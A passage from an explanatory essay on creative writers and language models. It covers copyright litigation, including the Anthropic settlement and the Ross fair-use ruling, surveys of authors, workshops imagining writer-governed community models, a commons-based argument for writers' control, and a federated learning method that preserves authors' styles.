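The agent who saw no legal recourse was partly wrong. In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. The company agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the deal in July 2026. By then, authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more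 than 482,000 books covered, according to the Associated Press story *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of 23 November, according to the official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

The settlement's $3,000 is far more than 23 cents, even if an author has to split it with a publisher, but it compensates for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys its books can train on them without asking, so the writers were largely right that they had no control over this use. The settlement also cannot give back the choice that many of them wanted.

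No US court has settled whether training language models is, in general, fair use, which is copying that US copyright law allows without permission. A 2025 case against Meta was decided on its own facts, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains. On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training can qualify as fair use, and the AI company, Ross Intelligence, lost, as Law360 reported in *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Ross had built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but lawyers expect other courts to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

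Groups that speak for authors and rights holders disagree about the ruling. Madigan welcomes it on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, which represents authors who write for the public benefit, calls it a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). In 2023, Authors Alliance told the US Copyright Office that most training is fair use and that licensing schemes would be unworkable and bad policy.

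Few authors in the MIT Press survey shared that view of permission, though its unpopularity doesn't affect whether it is legally sound. Gero's interviewees gave it some practical support, since they also doubted that anyone could get consent from so many people or pay them a meaningful sum. The Anthropic settlement is evidence against those doubts, because administrators have matched hundreds of thousands of books with people who claim them, though only after a lawsuit and with a lot of paperwork.

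### Whether models are competition

Most of Gero's interviewees thought that language models did not yet write well enough to compete with them. This finding has dated the most, since *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* found that models can now write at an expert level. Readers may still prefer to buy a novel from the person whose name is on it, as one interviewee expected, but writers can no longer count on models writing worse than they do. Whether training is legal may also depend on how well models write. Brand and colleagues call training a legal grey area largely because a model's output could compete with the books it learned from.

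British novelists were already more worried in early 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work* reports on a survey of 258 published novelists from February to May of that year. Just over half thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39% said it had already reduced their income, in some cases because they were getting less freelance work such as copywriting. Two-thirds of all respondents, who also included agents and publishing staff, considered romance writers extremely threatened, which supports the concern of the interviewee considering early retirement.

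These findings differ from Gero's partly because different kinds of writers answered. Her group included poets, one of whom had made $20 from poetry in a lifetime and had little income from it to lose. The Cambridge novelists also answered later, when the models were better. All of these studies relied on volunteers. Gero's team found some interviewees through friends and colleagues, and only about one in seven of the MIT Press authors replied. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

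The results on permission, however, are similar despite differences in country, profession and method. In the Cambridge survey, 86% of respondents preferred an opt-in system, and 93% of the novelists said they would probably or definitely withdraw their work under an opt-out one. The most popular choice among the novelists, picked by nearly half, was for a writers' union or society to handle licensing for everyone. Gero's interviewees would probably also have found this the least bad option, since they trusted other writers more than publishers, universities and governments.

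## Workshops on language models run by writers

Collective licensing might get writers better terms, but companies would still design and own the models. Gero is more interested in whether writers could build and run models themselves.

The plan that the Library Innovation Lab announced in December 2023 was a step towards this. Gero finished the first part, the interviews, but does not seem to have released the planned dataset or the model that might have followed. The lab's later summary of the fellowship covers only the interviews, the prize-winning paper and a series of workshops. The ACL Anthology, an archive of research on computers and language, lists no such dataset or model on its author page *Katy Gero*.

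The interviews suggest one possible reason. Gero had meant to publish the dataset openly, but many of the writers cared who used their work and for what, which nobody can control once strangers have downloaded it. Before anyone collected text, they had to work out how writers would want to run a model. *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap* (Guo, Schnitzler and Gero, 2026) describes the workshops on this question. Alicia Guo had also led the study of writers who already use AI.

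### Reasoning from metaphors

The team held four 90-minute online workshops in the first half of 2025. They received 131 sign-ups, and about 25 people attended each session. A little over half had used a language model for creative writing. The organisers paid nobody and collected no demographic information, because they wanted to build a community and did not want the writers to feel like research subjects.

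Few writers already have an opinion on how to govern a dataset, but most have used a library or brought a dish to a potluck and know roughly who does the work and who benefits. Metaphors let them start from that knowledge when thinking about datasets. The team also drew on the philosopher Donald Schön, who argued that a metaphor can both describe a problem and change how people see it.

The team changed its plan after two pilot workshops. In one, writers discussed how they would use a model and came up with familiar ideas for playful writing tools, so the team reduced that topic to a warm-up. In the other, writers used a worksheet to consider what a metaphor implied for consent, credit and compensation. These conditions, often proposed for the fair use of creative work, come from an initiative to protect traditional knowledge and culture. The writers found it hard to think in those terms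 and preferred to talk about people and their relationships. The team therefore based the final worksheet on who contributes to the model, who looks after it, who uses it, and what each of them gets.

In the main workshops, participants put metaphors on a shared online whiteboard, sorted them into clusters and split into groups to examine one or two in detail. They produced 259 metaphors, including a meerkat colony, a midwife, a drunk friend and graffiti in a bar bathroom. Fourteen groups analysed 22 of them.

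The organisers had started the brainstorming with five examples: a food co-op, a science experiment, a library, a seed bank and a community garden. Two of the three metaphors in the paper's title are close to these, so the many libraries, gardens and swaps are weak evidence of what writers would have thought of without the examples. The groups' reasoning about them is more informative.

One group compared a language model to a community garden. The garden's contributors are its members, who plant their own plots but share tools and a compost bin. Writers would likewise supply their own text and share computers and software. Some members also act as stewards, who maintain the garden and pull out invasive plants, as a model's stewards would discard text that did not serve the group. The members are also the garden's users, who take home vegetables, learn from one another and enjoy the company.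 Anyone willing to look after the garden can join.

The comparison is weakest for weeding. A gardener can see which plant is choking the others, but a steward can't easily tell which text is making a model worse. The metaphor also leaves open the important choice between separate plots and shared beds, since gardens can have either.

### What the writers wanted

All the groups regarded consent as essential, but few thought of it as something writers give only once. They wanted writers to be able to renew it, withdraw it or let it lapse. One participant asked what should happen to a model when the online group behind it becomes inactive, and whether it needed a "kill switch". Another group imagined a model that, like a forest, would stay the same size as it took in new text and cleared out old text. The library group was closer to current practice, since it treated publishing as consent.

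The groups were less sure about who should be allowed in. Many disliked contracts and gatekeeping, and one wanted models to be free for as many people as possible. But they realised that contributors would shape a model's character, so somebody might have to reject some text. Several settled on something like a church, where anyone can walk in, people who share its values tend to stay, and only some become priests.

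Most participants played down the importance of payment. They wanted recognition for their time and effort, and some wanted to see their own influence in the model's output. The group discussing bathroom graffiti liked the idea of "leaving a mark". Others doubted that anyone could trace influence so precisely, and one asked whether contributors might prefer to be anonymous.

A small model would make such a mark easier to notice. If 25 writers each gave one book of similar length, each book would be 4% of the group's text, more than 40,000 times its share of GPT-3's training data. Participants also wanted small models for privacy, ideally ones that ran on their own computers, because some hoped to use them with journals and unfinished work. They accepted that such models would be less capable. They were more interested in creative experiment than efficiency, and some welcomed a little friction.

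Some of these wishes conflict. If every member has a copy of the model at home, the group can't switch it off when consent lapses, and must trust each member to delete it. Such informal trust is realistic among 25 people who know one another, but much less so if the model is open to everybody.

### Why payment mattered less

Professional writers in the earlier interviews had mostly wanted to be paid. Guo and colleagues think the difference from the workshops comes from the roles people would have. A novelist whose book is used to train a company's model has no say in how it works and may never use it. In most of the workshop metaphors, the people who contribute also make and use the model, so they benefit without being paid. Even on Wikipedia, which has several ranks of editor, an ordinary contributor can rise to a formal role.

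The interviews give this explanation some support, since many of those writers would also have asked one model's owner for money and not another's.

The workshops attracted people who were likely to care less about money. Participants spent 90 minutes, unpaid, discussing a model "by creative writers, for creative writers", and the organisers deliberately steered them towards community governance and away from companies and governments. Some of the interviewees lived mainly on their creative writing, but nobody recorded how many workshop participants did. The model was also imaginary and had no revenue, so there was little money to discuss dividing.

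The workshops show that some writers would contribute to a shared model without payment, but not that writers in general would, or that the same people still would if the model made money. When metaphors involved money, such as tickets to an orchestra's concert or a business running a local electricity grid, participants started talking about payment. Some also worried that volunteer-run projects often don't last.

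### The argument of The Language Meadow

Gero argues more forcefully for writers' control in the un Projects essay, which begins with the example of Törbel, a village in Switzerland. Villagers there have owned meadows, forests and irrigation systems in common since at least 1224. Nobody was allowed to send more cows to the alpine pasture than they could feed through the winter. The villagers made cheese together and shared it among those who had contributed cattle, and the land stayed productive for centuries.

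In 1968 the American ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that arrangements like this ruin the pasture. Each herder gets the full benefit of an extra cow but bears only part of the damage to the grass, so everyone keeps adding cows. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom tested the idea against decades of fieldwork on shared forests, fisheries and pastures, including Törbel's. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom showed that people sometimes manage a shared resource for generations without exhausting it.

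Gero then applies this to books, which are property but also belong to a cultural commons from which other writers learn. Gero had recently read novels by Alexis Wright and Ian McEwan, neither of whom gave permission or needed to, and expects both to influence any novel Gero might write. People read and write slowly, so each is like a herder with only a few cows, while a technology company is like one with a great many cows who can afford to feed them all. Gero does not know whether the company's use of books should be illegal, but concludes that writers should own their work, build their own models, set the terms and monitor how people use them.

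Cows use up grass by grazing, but neither people nor machines use up a novel by reading it. The essay does not raise this objection directly, but it contains part of an answer. Gero fears that artists will lock their work away to stop companies from copying it, and that machine-made text will leave them unable to earn a living. In that case, the resources that could run out are writers' willingness to publish openly, readers' attention and the income that depends on it.

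This makes the comparison hold but weakens the conclusion. The rule in Törbel worked because it bound everyone who used the meadow. Ostrom listed clear boundaries, including who may use a resource, as the first feature of commons that last, which also counts against the workshops' preference for open access. Writers can set rules for their own model, but those rules don't bind a company that buys the same books and trains on them. Building a community model is more like fencing off a new meadow than saving the old one. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such models would not solve the problems of existing ones.

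### Refusing models or building them

Many writers want nothing to do with language models. They can challenge the firms that used their work without asking by boycotting the models, suing the firms or pressing governments for regulation. A model run by poets does not challenge the firms in any of these ways, and it still uses energy, may reproduce the biases in its text, and could make a technology that many writers regard as harmful seem more respectable.

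Gero calls refusal "powerful but also, I worry, limited" and asks what options writers would give up by refusing. Guo and colleagues note that refusal already has many advocates and say they wanted to make room for alternatives. They accept that refusal and lawsuits may be the best choice for some writers.

People can combine these approaches. A writer might boycott commercial models but join a data trust, a legal arrangement in which a trustee must act in the interests of the people who contribute data. The trust could license their work for scientific research only and take legal action over other uses. *Who Controls Knowledge in the Age of AI* (Brand, Carrera and colleagues, 2025) advises publishers to consider an AI company's climate impact and how affordable its models are before licensing books to it.

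In *Making a Literary Future with Artificial Intelligence* (Carrera, Gero and colleagues, 2026), a set of short statements in the Los Angeles Review of Books, Gero gives a different reason for building models. Gero says she "kind of" hates the technology and misses early models that were unsure whether they were a dog. Gero finds today's models more capable but more boring, because companies have designed them to be like executive assistants. Gero would like to see hundreds of odd little models, including some that know mostly about birds or refuse to discuss anything except the history of green tea. Better licensing would not meet this demand, because a company could pay every author fairly and still sell a dull model.

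The poet Christian Bök, writing in the same collection, objects to the demand for consent. He accuses poets of wanting everyone else's work for free and payment for their own, and compares AI systems to children, who are entitled to learn from their whole culture no matter who their guardian is. Gero's interviewees would probably disagree most with the claim that the guardian doesn't matter. Unlike a guardian, whose child grows up and leaves home, a company also keeps its model and sells access to it.

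Writers who experiment with language models may face disapproval from other writers. In The Writing Platform, the novelist Kate Pullinger describes coming home from the Aarhus conference with the idea of training a small model on decades of published work and keeping it on one computer. Pullinger half-jokingly asks readers to keep quiet about it, while another novelist was facing public accusations of using AI. In the Australian magazine Southerly, Jenny Hedley makes a similar case for small personal models and feels reproached by a colleague, Beau Windon, whose article asks whether it is time to bully people who use generative AI.

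### Obstacles to a community model

Hedley says that small models are already within reach of curious writers who will accept coding help from a large one. That condition is a problem for writers who want to avoid large models. Guo and colleagues say that writers also need enough technical knowledge to decide when to train a model and when to abandon it, and they warn researchers against becoming permanent go-betweens. Someone must also pay for the computing and keep the model running. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nick Montfort recommends that writers use BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that took hundreds of researchers to build.

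Writers can withdraw their work more easily from a small model, because a group can train a new version without a book rather than try to remove the book's influence from the finished model. Retraining a huge commercial model would be prohibitively expensive, but a small group could retrain its model every year, and writers' consent would then last for only one version.

The shortage of text is harder to solve. If a hundred writers each gave five books, they would have about 300 megabytes, or 0.04% as much text as GPT-3 was trained on. A group that size would almost certainly have to adapt an existing model, and in 2025 Gero and colleagues knew of no large language model trained on creative writing whose authors had agreed to share it. The training data for some non-profit models, such as Olmo, is more open, so writers can find out what it includes, but this does not mean that anyone asked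 the authors for permission.

Gero's recent research at Sydney deals with another difficulty, which is that a shared model may make its members sound alike. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FAVoR*, study federated learning, a way for people to train a model together without handing over their texts. They leave the main model unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of additional numbers that alters its output. In each round:

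1. A central server sends the shared adapter to a number of authors.
2. Each author's computer trains a copy on that author's writing and sends back only the changes to the numbers.
3. The computer also trains a private version of the adapter to match the author's style, and keeps it.
4. The server averages the changes from all the authors and adds them to the shared adapter.

Standard methods average everything, and so blend the authors' styles. In FAVoR, the private version never enters the average. To train it, the computer tries to minimise

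prediction error + 0.3 × (1 − cos(z, q))

The list of numbers q describes the author's usual style, and z describes the adapted model's style in the same way. When q and z point in the same direction, their cosine is 1 and the second term is zero. In the garden metaphor, the authors share tools but keep separate plots.

The team tested this with posts by 50 bloggers. Each model continued an unseen post, and a program guessed which blogger's style the continuation matched. The program was right 40% of the time with FAVoR, 29% with the best of the other shared methods and 20% with plain averaging. Removing the style term from the formula reduced FAVoR's score only to 38%, so most of the benefit came from keeping part of each adapter private. In a small check, three people chose which of two authors a passage resembled. They were right 92% of the time for FAVoR and 68% for one of the other methods.

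These tests measure stylistic resemblance, not quality. Authors who trained alone kept their style almost as well as those who shared. Sharing helped most when a new author had only eight pieces of text to train on, and it had no reliable advantage with 16 or more. A beginner could therefore gain a good deal from joining a group, while an established novelist may have little stylistic reason to join.

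FAVoR also gives contributors less protection than it might seem. Their texts stay with them, but the changes they send to the server could still contain memorised passages, and the team did not test for this. Deleting an author's private adapter would not remove what that author had already added to the shared one. The researchers say that publishing something online is not blanket consent to having a machine imitate its author's style, yet they used public blogs and Reddit stories in their experiments. A writers' group could use its members' work instead, but it would still need an underlying model like the one the researchers used, Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba.
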